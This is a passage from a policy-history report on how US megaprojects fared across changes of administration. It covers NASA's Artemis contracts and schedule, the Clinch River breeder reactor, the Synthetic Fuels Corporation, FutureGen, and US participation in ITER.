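| HALO, Gateway's living quarters (Northrop Grumman) | $1.3 billion; May 2025 | $1.9 billion; October 2026 | No cost projection; July 2031 |

The auditors projected the delivery dates by running the contractors' schedule files through a NASA forecasting tool. To project costs, they collected the contractors' regular estimates of the final price and extended the past growth in those estimates with exponential smoothing, a statistical method that gives more weight to recent data. They did not interview NASA officials, and they had too little data to project HALO's cost.

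This approach assumes that a contractor's performance will stay about the same, so it can overestimate costs when performance improves. In 2024 the same office warned that the launch tower could cost $2.5 billion. It later lowered the figure to $2 billion after Bechtel performed better during construction.

The main finding does not depend on the projections, because the four projects were already late and their contracts had already doubled in value. For the three projects with cost projections, the auditors' figures exceed the contractors' latest estimates by only about $1 billion in total.

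Contractors caused part of the cost growth. Bechtel underestimated how complex the tower would be, and in 2025 the subcontractor that made HALO's main structure found widespread corrosion in it. But NASA's own changes of plan also raised costs. By 2025, NASA's changes had added $203 million to the adapter contract, while overruns by Dynetics had added $62 million. NASA was in a hurry, so it hired Bechtel to build a tower for a rocket stage whose requirements were not final.

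The Moon deadline was a major reason for the hurry. NASA gave the HALO contract to Northrop Grumman without competition in 2019 because it judged that no other company could build the module in time. The company's 2021 contract set a launch target of November 2024, although several analyses had put the chance of meeting that date below 1 percent. An independent review board later warned that unrealistic schedules might be leading engineers to make worse decisions.

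NASA accepted the auditors' history of the four projects and cited it as support for the new plan, but objected that their projections assumed the old approach would continue. The auditors showed that continuing would have been expensive, but not how much NASA will save by stopping, because their memo leaves out the cost of what NASA will build instead. SLS, for example, still needs a new second stage because the company that made the existing one has shut down the production line. The full audit, still under way, will also cover the effects on workers, contractors and foreign partners.

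### The schedule in December 2026

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 (Stahl, 2026, *What we know about Artemis III*). NASA plans to launch Artemis III in summer 2027 on a 14-day flight in which Orion would dock with test versions of landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. In September, Isaacman told staff that the mission was about three months behind and that summer was the "best-case scenario" (Sauers, 2026, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*). *Artemis III Crew Inspects Orion Ahead of 2027 Orbital Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026), published on December 4, still gives 2027 for that flight and 2028 for the Artemis IV landing.

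The landers are the larger risk. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported in October that NASA will not choose between them until testing shows which is better. Each company must first complete a demonstration flight without a crew. SpaceX must also fill a fuel depot in orbit with a series of tanker flights, according to ECOticias' *NASA is targeting summer 2027 for Artemis III, a 14-day test flight* (2026). Its Starship rocket first reached orbit only on September 28, 2026. Blue Origin is rebuilding a launch pad and investigating a failure with NASA's help, according to a staff message that Cowing (2026) published as *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA*.

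Two landings in 2028 therefore look unlikely, and even one would need nearly everything to go right. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so if the first landing slipped by a year, it would happen under another president. Congress will change sooner, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 (Smith, 2026, *What's Happening in Space Policy November 8-14, 2026*) and will write the spending bills from January 2027.

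George W. Bush scheduled his Moon landing for more than a decade after he left office, which gave later presidents time to cancel it. Isaacman wants to finish his main milestones within Trump's term. A short deadline gives a successor less time to interfere, but the previous deadline of 2024 was also set to fall within Trump's time in office. It contributed to the rushed contracts that NASA has now stopped.

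### Did a strategy survive, or only the hardware?

Some of the equipment for Artemis is older than the program, and some has already changed purpose within it.

| Hardware | First purpose | Later uses |
|---|---|---|
| RS-25 engines | Space Shuttle | SLS core stage |
| Solid rocket boosters | Space Shuttle | Lengthened for Ares I, then used on SLS |
| Orion | Constellation's flights to the station and the Moon | Escape vehicle in Obama's April 2010 proposal, asteroid missions, Artemis |
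| Power and Propulsion Element | Gateway | SR-1 Freedom, a nuclear-powered spacecraft due to leave for Mars in 2028 |

The same companies also stayed involved. Lockheed Martin still builds Orion, and Boeing, which was to build the upper stage of Ares I, builds the core of SLS. Both companies supported the February 2026 plan, under which Boeing would lose the new upper stage but SLS would launch more often. In 2025 the White House had proposed retiring SLS and Orion after Artemis III. Congress instead provided $4.1 billion for SLS over four years, according to *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report*.

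Isaacman told senators that almost all of SLS is repurposed Shuttle hardware, which earlier officials kept partly to protect the industrial base. He was defending a new plan and had reason to criticize the old one, but the 2010 act supports him, since Congress specified the rocket in much more detail than its missions. A rocket has contractors and workers in particular states, whose representatives will defend it. Presidents have much more easily changed destinations and sequences of test flights, which have no such constituency.

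Keeping the hardware also limited the strategies later officials could choose. Orion carries too little propellant to enter low lunar orbit and return to Earth, which is one reason NASA planned to gather its spacecraft in a distant, elongated orbit. Both lander companies told NASA they did not prefer that orbit. The current plan avoids the problem by having SpaceX's lander push Orion toward the Moon.

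The surviving hardware still preserved the option of returning to the Moon. When Trump chose the Moon in 2017, NASA already had a capsule and a heavy rocket in development, and a crew flew around the Moon less than nine years later. The first President Bush's initiative had left nothing comparable for his son to use in 2004. Preserving the option was expensive, however, and Isaacman puts the spending so far at more than $100 billion.

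Keeping a program's hardware does not preserve its operating experience. In a report that the Congressional Research Service cites, the National Academies warned that abrupt changes of direction can create risk because people lose that experience. Long gaps between launches can create the same risk. About a fifth of NASA's civil servants also left during the staff cuts of 2025. The extra test flight in the 2026 plan should reduce the danger to the first landing crew. But Isaacman added it by announcement, without a new law, and a later administrator under pressure to land sooner could remove it the same way.

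## Three energy projects: Clinch River, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation and FutureGen

NASA's Moon hardware outlasted several changes of goal, partly because many states depended on the work. Three large energy projects also had powerful defenders, but none reached its goal. Each depended on a price that planners expected to rise. The Clinch River breeder reactor made sense only if uranium became scarce, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation only if oil stayed expensive. FutureGen, a coal plant designed to bury its carbon dioxide, depended on power companies having to pay to release it.

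New presidents from the other party opposed Clinch River and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. But Congress ended Clinch River under a president who wanted to keep it, and two administrations that had supported FutureGen each ended it.

### Clinch River

Ordinary reactors get most of their energy from uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. According to GAO's *The Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor* (1982), they use less than 1 percent of the energy that natural uranium could supply. A breeder reactor can use much of the rest. Its plutonium core sits inside a blanket of natural uranium, and neutrons from the core turn the common form, uranium-238, into more plutonium. A chemical plant then separates this plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Because a breeder can make more plutonium than it burns, a country with enough breeders could make its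 uranium last for hundreds of years.

Reprocessing worried people who wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Used fuel is too radioactive to handle easily, but the plutonium separated by reprocessing can be used in a bomb. India used plutonium from a research reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. An electricity system built on breeders would move tons of plutonium between factories and power plants, and any country that copied it would have material for weapons. President Gerald Ford's administration raised this concern in 1976, before Jimmy Carter took office.

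Richard Nixon had made the breeder reactor a priority. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran federal nuclear research, expected the country to have 800 to 1,500 nuclear plants by 2000, enough to strain the supply of cheap uranium. Clinch River, a 375-megawatt plant near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was meant to test whether a breeder could work on a utility's grid.

Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, attributes a more political motive to Nixon. Nixon was losing a fight with Congress over a supersonic airliner, and a former adviser recalled that the president wanted another big engineering project even though he doubted the reactor would pay. Sokolski campaigned against the reactor in the early 1980s, so his account should be read with some caution.

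Carter tried to stop the Clinch River project within months of taking office in January 1977. In May he proposed deferring $31.8 million that Congress had appropriated for it. Senators Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican, and Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat, asked GAO to review the move. They argued that Carter should have proposed a rescission, which would have needed Congress's approval.

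On November 5 Carter vetoed the bill that authorized the Energy Department's civilian programs and included $80 million for Clinch River. The American Nuclear Society's *Clinch River in the Spotlight* (2022) reprints a magazine report from that December that gives his three reasons. He thought the project would interfere with his effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and he considered it technically obsolete and economically unsound.

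The veto did not block the money, which was in a separate appropriations bill that had already cleared both chambers and needed only a formal final vote. Congressional leaders warned Carter that he would face the same $80 million again within weeks. Meanwhile, the veto held up other programs that could not start without an authorization, including research on electric vehicles and loan guarantees for synthetic fuels.

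Congress kept paying for Clinch River. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics*, Baker and Jackson obtained a GAO opinion that Carter's termination was "substantially inconsistent" with the project's original authorization. Carter therefore needed a new law to end it, and Congress would not pass one. He complained in the American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement* that the government was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on the reactor. The stalemate had lasted two years by May 1979, when GAO published *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor*.

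Carter did prevent construction. His administration got the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to suspend licensing in 1977, and the Energy Department could not begin work at the site without a license. But engineers kept designing the plant and ordering parts. By mid-1982 the design was about 90 percent complete, and suppliers had delivered or taken orders for about 60 percent of the hardware.

GAO disputed Carter's main argument, concluding that ending the project would not reduce the risk of proliferation because studies had found no other fuel cycle with reprocessing that was much safer. But those studies made an exception for ordinary reactors whose used fuel is not reprocessed, the system American power plants already used. GAO's finding is therefore weak evidence against Carter, who could have kept that system by not building breeders. A better objection is that other countries were building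 breeders anyway. Nine were operating outside the United States by 1982, and France planned to start a 1,200-megawatt one the following year.

Ronald Reagan reversed Carter's policy in 1981 and made the breeder one of the highest priorities in his energy budget, and licensing resumed that September. The choice fitted poorly with his other policies. The League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1981) points out that his budget director, David Stockman, had opposed the reactor on economic grounds while in Congress. Reagan's science adviser said that when the government had to cut technical projects, it should cut demonstration plants first, and Clinch River was a demonstration plant.

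Congress was losing patience too. In May 1981 the House Science Committee voted 22 to 18 against Reagan's request for $254 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor*. Baker had become Senate majority leader by then, and he kept the project alive by very small margins. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members of Congress, recorded these votes:

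| Date | Chamber | Against the project | For the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | House | 186 | 206 |
| 1981 | Senate | 46 | 48 |
| December 1982 | Senate | 48 | 49 |
| October 1983 | Senate | 56 | 40 |

The votes were on different questions. According to the League of Conservation Voters, the 1981 Senate amendment was an attempt to halve the year's funding, while the funding preserved in December 1982 paid for engineering and site preparation but not for construction.

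Clinch River's official cost estimate rose from about $700 million in 1972 to $1.7 billion in 1974 and $3.2 billion by mid-1982. That December, GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) compared the $699 million that Congress had authorized with a new estimate of $3.6 billion, which left out the plutonium fuel. Inflation explains part of the growth, since consumer prices more than doubled between 1972 and 1982 and the 1982 estimates also included expected inflation in later years.

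Critics used larger figures. Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982) reported that the government had spent over $1 billion and that, by GAO's estimate, finishing the plant might cost another $7.5 billion. That estimate included $3.9 billion in interest on government borrowing. Sokolski writes that projections reached 20 times the original estimate, which is about right if one starts from an early figure of $400 million and includes the interest. Electric utilities had pledged $257 million, but private companies were due to pay only about 11 percent of a $3.2 billion total.

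Meanwhile, the need for the reactor was becoming less urgent. By 1982 the Energy Department expected only 145 to 185 nuclear plants by 2000, and its latest study suggested that a commercial breeder would become economical between 2025 and 2035. GAO still considered a plant like Clinch River the logical next step if the country wanted nuclear power as a long-term option. Because GAO valued the project as research, a late commercial date mattered less to it.

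Conservatives then joined the environmentalists who had opposed the project for years. Sokolski, who worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, says he won over its research director by pointing out that the reactor was in Baker's home state. Many conservatives disliked Baker, who had pushed a tax increase through the Senate in 1982. Staff in Stockman's budget office also passed Sokolski information. He says two late developments also helped defeat the project. An Energy Department video showed concrete exploding on contact with liquid sodium, the reactor's coolant, and the Congressional Budget Office found that a last plan to finance the plant with loan guarantees would only raise its final cost.

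On October 26, 1983, Baker told the Senate that it had already said "everything we know, and maybe a little more" about the project, according to the Congressional Record (1983). Senators then voted 56 to 40 for a motion to block the funding. The Reagan administration opposed the motion, according to the League of Conservation Voters. Sokolski attributes the result to 16 former supporters who changed sides, but 16 was the margin of the vote, and the number of senators voting against the project had risen by only eight since the previous December.

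Reagan was still president and his party still controlled the Senate, so a change of president does not explain the final vote. Carter's election may still have mattered, because licensing stopped for about four years. The 1976 plan called for the reactor to start running in 1983, but by 1982 the expected date was 1990. Without that delay, senators in 1983 might have been voting on a nearly finished plant, which would have been much harder to give up. Workers had begun to clear the site only thirteen months before the vote.

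### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had much stronger legal protection than Clinch River, but it lasted less than six years. Congress created it on June 30, 1980, after the revolution in Iran pushed up oil prices. Companies make synthetic fuels from coal, oil shale or tar sands as substitutes for petroleum and natural gas. These fuels cost more than ordinary oil, so a company that built a plant could lose everything if oil prices fell.

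The corporation was supposed to take on part of that risk. Resources for the Future's *Whither Synfuels* lists the corporation's tools in order of priority. Price guarantees came first. Under these, the government would pay the difference if a plant had to sell its fuel below an agreed price. Purchase agreements, loan guarantees and loans followed. The corporation could build its own plants only as a last resort.

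The *Energy Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 1980) set a national goal of having the capacity to produce at least 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The 1992 goal was roughly an eighth of the oil the country used each day in 1980. Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* gives that goal as 1.5 million, but 2 million appears in several places in the statute.

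Congress expected the work to outlast Carter and wrote several protections into the law:

- A board of seven directors ran the corporation, with no more than four from one party. They served seven-year terms, and the first terms ran from one to seven years so that only one would expire each year.
- The president could remove a director only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- The law authorized $20 billion at the start, with no fiscal-year limit, so the corporation would not have to ask for new money every year.
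- The president could not close the corporation before September 30, 1992, and even then could do so early only if the board recommended it. Otherwise it would close in 1997.

The financial protection was weaker than it looked. Of the $88 billion government commitment described in EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, $68 billion was only a ceiling on what Congress might authorize later. The corporation could get any of that money only after submitting a strategy that both chambers approved. Other agencies could also commit up to $5.2 billion of the original $20 billion before the corporation did.

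A president who could not fire the directors could still stop the corporation by leaving enough board seats vacant. The board needed a majority of its members present to meet, and it needed four votes, a majority of all seven seats, to act. The president nominated the directors, and the law set no deadline for filling an empty seat.

Reagan, who opposed government involvement in markets, defeated Carter four months after the law passed. The rule against removing directors did not protect Carter's choices, because the Senate had not confirmed them and they held only temporary appointments. Reagan named a new board under Edward Noble, a businessman. The staggered terms were meant to stop one president from choosing the whole board at once, but they could not do so until a confirmed board was in place.

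The average price American refiners paid for imported crude oil then fell from about $37 a barrel in 1981 to $27 in 1985. In May 1982 Exxon abandoned Colony, a huge oil shale project in Colorado, although its partner had a federal loan guarantee. Other companies withdrew their proposals to the corporation. By February 1983 the Congressional Research Service (1983) thought that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987, at most 12 percent of the first target, would be a major achievement. The options it set out for Congress included abolishing the corporation.

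The corporation's own conduct made it harder to defend. Two of its presidents resigned within a year, in 1983 and 1984, amid questions about management and conflicts of interest. Further departures left the board without a quorum in the spring of 1984, and it could not approve projects for most of the rest of that year. Reagan delayed filling the seats and first asked Congress to take back much of the corporation's money. Congress rescinded more than $7 billion in two steps that year.

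Reagan finally appointed new directors, but by then members of both parties wanted to close the corporation. In December 1985 he signed a bill that took away nearly all its uncommitted money. The bill set an end date of mid-April 1986, according to Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels*. Another law, which Reagan signed on April 7, 1986, required the directors to give up their duties and allowed 120 days to close the corporation, according to the U.S. Code. The ban on closing the corporation before 1992 did not protect it, because the ban restricted only the president and Congress could override it with an ordinary law.

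The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had spent less than $1 billion, a small loss compared with the sums at stake. It would probably have lost much more if its board had moved faster. In 1985 the owners of Great Plains, a North Dakota plant that turned coal into gas, defaulted on about $1.5 billion in loans guaranteed by the Energy Department. Oil prices fell by almost half the following year, which would have hurt any other plants that had opened by then.

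Resources for the Future blames the law's design. It argues that the government should have paid companies to find out which processes worked and what they cost, and that the production targets distorted that effort. This seems right, since a few plants of different kinds could have provided most of that information at any oil price. The corporation supported a similar project, Cool Water, a California plant that turned coal into gas and burned the gas to generate electricity. It ran successfully for about five years. Congress also moved about $400 million of the corporation's money into a new Energy Department program for cleaner ways to burn coal.

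### FutureGen

George W. Bush announced FutureGen in February 2003 as a $1 billion partnership to build the world's first coal plant with almost no emissions. The design extended the process that Cool Water had tested. The plant would turn coal into a gas made mostly of hydrogen, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide. It would remove the carbon dioxide while the gas was under high pressure, which is easier than filtering it out of chimney smoke, then burn the remaining gas in a turbine. A pipeline would carry the carbon dioxide to a site where pumps could force it deep underground.

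According to GAO's *Clean Coal* (2009), the planned 275-megawatt plant would capture 90 percent of its carbon dioxide and store at least 1 million metric tons a year. Construction would begin in 2009 and operations in 2012. An alliance of coal and power companies agreed to pay 26 percent of the cost, and the Energy Department would cover the other 74 percent, some of which it hoped to get from foreign governments.

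Bush's own administration cancelled this version on January 30, 2008, about a year before he left office. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman told Congress that a different approach would be "an all-around better investment for Americans," according to Government Executive's *Energy Department restructures clean coal program* (2008). The department would help pay to add carbon capture to several commercial plants instead of paying for a complete new plant. Companies would have to cover at least half the cost of adding it.

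Bodman's main reason was cost. He said the estimate had nearly doubled, from $950 million to $1.8 billion, but GAO found that the two figures were not comparable. The department's $950 million was in 2004 dollars, while the companies' $1.8 billion included inflation through 2017. On a comparable basis, the new estimate was about $1.3 billion, an increase of 39 percent.

An increase of about $370 million was still large for a project that had not broken ground, and the department had reason to worry about its share. The Department of Energy's *FutureGen Fact Sheet* points out that taxpayers might also have had to cover 74 percent of any further increases. Cement prices had risen about 30 percent between 2004 and 2006. But officials told GAO that they had no written analysis to support their prediction that costs would keep climbing.

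The department could also have waited for a more detailed design and cost estimate, which the companies were due to deliver in June 2008, less than five months after the cancellation. The department's own coal specialists had studied 13 smaller changes, several of which might have saved $30 million to $55 million each, and had not recommended cancelling the plant. They began work on the replacement only after senior officials told them to.

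The choice of site explains the department's withdrawal only in part, at most. Some of the timing looks political. In December 2007 the companies announced, against the department's advice, that they had chosen Mattoon, Illinois, over two sites in Texas, Bush's home state, and the department ended the partnership six weeks later. But the department had been trying to renegotiate its share of the cost since October, before anyone knew which site had won.

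The replacement program's goals for each plant were at least 81 percent carbon capture and 1 million metric tons of storage a year, which many companies thought too strict. The department received only a few applications, some for projects outside the program's scope, and had chosen none by early February 2009. By then the original project had lost a year.

Barack Obama, a former senator from Illinois, took office in January 2009. Power Magazine reported that his energy secretary, Steven Chu, stressed FutureGen's importance after GAO released its findings that March. In June, Chu announced support for a plant in Mattoon. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a critic of the project, attributes the decision to pressure to continue the project there. Two of the four House members who had asked GAO to investigate were from Illinois. The February 2009 stimulus law provided about $1 billion, so FutureGen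 did not need a new appropriation each year.

In August 2010 the Energy Department changed the revived project again, dropping the new gasification plant and proposing to refit an old generating unit in Meredosia, also in Illinois. The unit would burn coal in oxygen mixed with recycled carbon dioxide, so its exhaust would be mainly carbon dioxide and water vapor. This version, FutureGen 2.0, kept the name, the industry alliance and the goal of storing carbon dioxide. Mattoon, which would have received only the storage site, withdrew.

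Any stimulus money the project had not spent by September 30, 2015, would expire. The power company Ameren, which owned the plant, gave up its leading role in 2011, and lawsuits followed over an air permit and the price of the electricity. The project's cost had reached about $1.7 billion, and the alliance also had trouble raising the private share. Companies had little commercial reason to pay for carbon capture after a bill to limit emissions failed in the Senate in 2010.

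In February 2015 the Energy Department suspended its support because the alliance could no longer finish in time. The department had spent about $200 million. Republicans had taken control of the Senate a month earlier, but the deadline came from the 2009 stimulus law and general rules on when appropriations expire. The funding arrangement had protected FutureGen from annual votes, but it also left the project with no easy way to get more time.

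### Who ended them, and when

| Ending | Who decided | The president's position |
|---|---|---|
| Clinch River, October 1983 | Congress | Reagan, in his third year, wanted to keep it |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation, December 1985 to April 1986 | Congress and the president | Reagan, in his fifth and sixth years, supported closing it |
| FutureGen, January 2008 | Energy Department | Bush, in his eighth year, had launched it |
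| FutureGen 2.0, February 2015 | Energy Department | Obama, in his seventh year, had revived it |

None of the three projects was cancelled in the first two years of a new presidency, and a new president from the other party revived FutureGen. But GAO had criticized the cancellation, and Obama had inherited a recession that led Congress to spend heavily on construction, so the change of party does not fully explain the revival.

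The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is the best case for blaming turnover, although Reagan's election probably explains its low spending better than its failure. Carter had signed the law that created the corporation. Reagan disliked the idea, chose the board and later let the board run short of members. But the corporation's prospects had also worsened badly by 1984, and the House, which Democrats controlled throughout, voted with the Senate to close it. If Carter had won in 1980, his directors would probably have signed more contracts while oil was expensive. The corporation might then have lasted a few years longer and lost far more money, but it seems very unlikely that it would have come near its targets.

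Carter and Reagan each inherited a project they disliked but could not end alone. Carter delayed Clinch River through the licensing process, and Reagan delayed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation by leaving board seats vacant. Delay worked because the case for both projects weakened as forecasts of nuclear growth collapsed and oil prices fell. If oil had returned to its 1981 price in 1984, Congress would probably have pressed Reagan to fill the board instead of taking back the corporation's money.

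## US fusion research and the withdrawal from and return to ITER

The oil shocks that led Congress to create the Synthetic Fuels Corporation also raised spending on fusion research. Both the corporation and fusion research lost support when oil became cheap again. Congress closed the corporation but only shrank the fusion program. In 1998 it pulled the United States out of ITER, an international fusion reactor. The country rejoined the talks in 2003, under a different president, but paid almost nothing toward the project in 2008.

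### What ITER is for

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. Most reactor designs use deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, at temperatures that turn them into a plasma, a gas of charged particles. ITER is based on the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds the plasma in place with magnetic fields. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which carries about 20 percent of the energy and can heat the plasma. The National Research Council (2002) called a plasma "burning" when more than half of its heating comes from fusion. No experiment had reached that point at the time.

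ITER, now under construction in southern France, is supposed to produce and sustain a burning plasma. According to the National Academies' *A Review of the DOE Plan for U.S. Participation in ITER*, the goal is 500 megawatts of fusion power for 400 seconds. ITER is meant to show that a fusion power plant could work, but it will not generate electricity itself.

### The 1980 plan and MFTF-B

Federal spending on magnetic fusion grew from about $30 million a year in 1970 to more than $300 million by 1980. In *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future*, Conn (1999) traces the growth to the 1973 oil shock, after which officials asked fusion researchers what they could deliver and how soon. Conn, a fusion researcher, took part in much of this history and chaired the Energy Department's fusion advisory committee in the mid-1990s.

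In October 1980 Jimmy Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which called for larger budgets and a demonstration power plant around 2000 but did not supply the money. Ronald Reagan took office three months later, and his administration held that government should pay for long-term research and leave demonstration plants to companies. After almost two years of review, it decided to keep supporting fusion as research and largely ignored the plan for a demonstration plant.

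Reagan's principle does not fully explain this, because he made an exception for Clinch River. The National Academies attribute the act's failure to the end of the energy crisis. The change of president and the fall in oil prices came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

Fusion funding kept rising until it peaked at about $450 million around 1984. That was still too little to run two large machines, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton and MFTF-B at the Livermore laboratory in California. Unlike TFTR, MFTF-B was a magnetic mirror machine, which holds plasma in a straight tube with stronger magnetic fields at the ends to push escaping particles back.

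The Energy Department finished the MFTF-B mirror machine in 1986 and immediately shut it down, after spending nearly $400 million on it. Smaller mirror machines had performed worse than researchers expected, while tokamaks were doing well. The department had started two expensive machines when budgets were growing and could afford to operate only one, a problem unrelated to any election.

### From the Geneva summit to the withdrawal

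ITER grew out of the November 1985 summit in Geneva between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist who advised Gorbachev, had promoted the idea of a joint project. The two leaders endorsed it in their closing statement, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan later designed a reactor together.

ITER survived the next two changes of president, but the American fusion program came to depend on it. When budgets tightened in the early 1990s, fusion researchers gave up a large non-tokamak machine at Los Alamos, and the Energy Department cancelled a domestic burning-plasma experiment. Most of the remaining work supported tokamaks and ITER. By 1995 the program's future depended on ITER, at a cost of roughly $10 billion, and a new American tokamak, at about $1 billion.

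Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, a year after the Super Collider was cancelled, and set out to balance the budget. They were wary of projects that would need much more money later. Fusion funding fell 38 percent, from $365 million in fiscal 1995 to $225 million in fiscal 1997. The new tokamak was cancelled, and TFTR closed.

Congress also told the department to reconsider the program's purpose. In 1996 the department dropped its timetable for developing a power plant and made plasma science the main goal, with energy as a distant aim. Conn's committee recommended this strategy.

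By 1998, ITER's design phase was ending and its estimated cost had passed $8 billion, according to AIP's *U.S. May Consider Rejoining ITER* (2002). Clinton's energy secretary, Bill Richardson, signed a one-year extension of US participation. Congress then cut ITER funding from over $50 million to $12.2 million, to finish and close out the work. It also directed the Energy Department not to sign another extension without written consent from the committees that authorize and fund its programs. AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) also mentions concerns about the project's management.

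Turnover in Congress mattered more for fusion than it had for the Super Collider. Fusion funding had been fairly steady at around $360 million, but it fell by more than a third within two budgets of the Republican victory. The withdrawal from ITER is less clearly a result of that election. It came four years later, when the cost had become a serious problem and the agreement's expiration made it easy to leave.

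### FIRE and the decision to return

The withdrawal left American physicists without a burning-plasma experiment, so they worked on a smaller one of their own, the Fusion Ignition Research Experiment (FIRE). Meanwhile, the remaining ITER partners redesigned their reactor and reduced its estimated cost to about $5 billion.

In November 2001 Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Ralph Hall, its senior Democrat, urged the administration to look at ITER again. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham agreed in January 2002 but promised to move carefully, because joining "could imply commitment beyond this Administration."

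Three rounds of scientific review followed that year. Fusion researchers met in Snowmass, Colorado, in July and agreed that the country should pursue a burning-plasma experiment. In September the department's advisory committee endorsed the plan described in Physics Today's *Fusion Energy Panel Urges US to Rejoin ITER* (2002). The United States would seek to join ITER and keep developing FIRE, which it would build if ITER failed and drop if ITER went ahead.

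In December the National Research Council also recommended entering the negotiations, provided that the government kept a strong research program at home. It estimated that doing both would require a very large increase in fusion funding.

George W. Bush approved the return to ITER on January 30, 2003. Ray Orbach, who ran the Department of Energy's science office, had argued for fusion as a response to global warming. According to Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003), Bush's administration did not share that concern and tied the decision to its program for hydrogen-powered cars, because fusion plants could also make hydrogen. FIRE, a proposed US fusion experiment, was never built, and the department now uses the acronym for an unrelated group of research partnerships.

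Bush's election probably wasn't essential to the US return to ITER. Richardson had tried to keep the United States in the project, so a Democratic successor to Clinton might well have rejoined too. ITER's price had fallen by almost half, and another Republican had replaced James Sensenbrenner, an ITER critic, as chairman of the House Science Committee.

### What the absence cost

The United States kept some influence over ITER's design despite its withdrawal. The partners adopted changes that Americans had advocated, according to the National Academies, and US scientists judged the new version favorably. The United States returned before the partners chose the French site in 2005. It owes one-eleventh of the construction contributions, the same as every other member except the European Union, which owes five-elevenths as host.

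The harm to domestic research was greater, though the budget cuts probably caused more of it than the withdrawal did. In 2002 the National Research Council warned that the United States risked falling out of the leading group in fusion. The largest machines were abroad, the US technology program had nearly disappeared, and other countries had taken many of the engineering steps needed before a burning-plasma experiment.

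The other ITER partners postponed construction and started looking for savings in 1998, as the design phase ended and before the United States withdrew. Losing a partner may also have pushed them to economize, and defenders of the withdrawal can point to the smaller, cheaper reactor that the United States later joined. If the United States had kept paying $50 million a year, it would have spent about $190 million more through fiscal 2002 and taken part in the redesign directly.

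The lower estimate of $5 billion, which left out contingency and some research, did not hold, and the expected cost of the US share has since grown greatly. The later figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Date | Estimated US cost | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | About $500 million | A tenth of construction, over eight years | Physics Today |
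| January 2008 | $1.45 billion to $2.2 billion | Preliminary range | Department of Energy |
| After a 2013 request from Congress | $4 billion to $6.5 billion | Hardware and cash contributions | Department of Energy |
| December 2023 | $6.5 billion | Entire US project, with $1.36 billion for contingency | Department of Energy |

These estimates differ in scope and are not adjusted for inflation, but that cannot account for a thirteenfold increase. The department blames delays, design changes, funding constraints and poor management at the international organization, among other causes. Congress was right to distrust ITER's cost estimates in 1998, but the estimates made after the five-year US withdrawal were also unreliable.

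### The missing payment of 2008

The United States signed the agreement to build ITER in November 2006, and the organization that runs the project was formally established in October 2007. Two months later, Congress provided nothing for the US contribution in fiscal 2008, although the administration had requested $160 million. It allowed $10.7 million for related research and barred the Department of Energy from moving other fusion money to ITER.

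Bush was still president, and his administration assured ITER's director that it was trying to fix the funding problem. The US project office shrank to a core team. The US still owed the missed contributions under the agreement, so Congress had only postponed the cost, but the agreement could not make Congress appropriate the money on time.

### ITER and private fusion in 2026

Donald Trump's administration has twice tried to reduce the US contribution to ITER. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification* proposed cutting it from $200 million to $77.5 million. Congress provided $170.7 million, all of it for hardware and none for cash payments to the ITER organization. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $77.5 million, also with no cash payments, while it reassesses ITER's place in US strategy. Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by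 late November 2026.

Congress has appropriated about $3.3 billion of the $6.5 billion so far. At the requested $77.5 million a year, funding the rest would take about 42 years, or 24 if the project needed none of its contingency money. The department's schedule has US deliveries finishing in late 2039, so later budgets would have to rise sharply to meet it. American factories have made much of the reactor's central magnet, and the department expected to ship the magnet's last two modules in fiscal 2026.

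ITER took about 30 percent of the department's fusion budget from 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. It would take about 10 percent under the 2027 request, while partnerships with private companies would receive $135 million, up from $71 million in 2025. Some of these awards are small, such as the $8.5 million the department announced in November 2026 to connect companies with national laboratories and universities (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *DOE's Office of Science Announces $8.5 Million for Innovative Fusion Energy*, 2026).

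Officials argue that public money brings in private investment. The head of ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for risky energy research, told Axios (*Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts*, 2026) that $134 million of its spending over 12 years had attracted $1.5 billion from private sources. Some of those investors might have put money in without the agency's spending.

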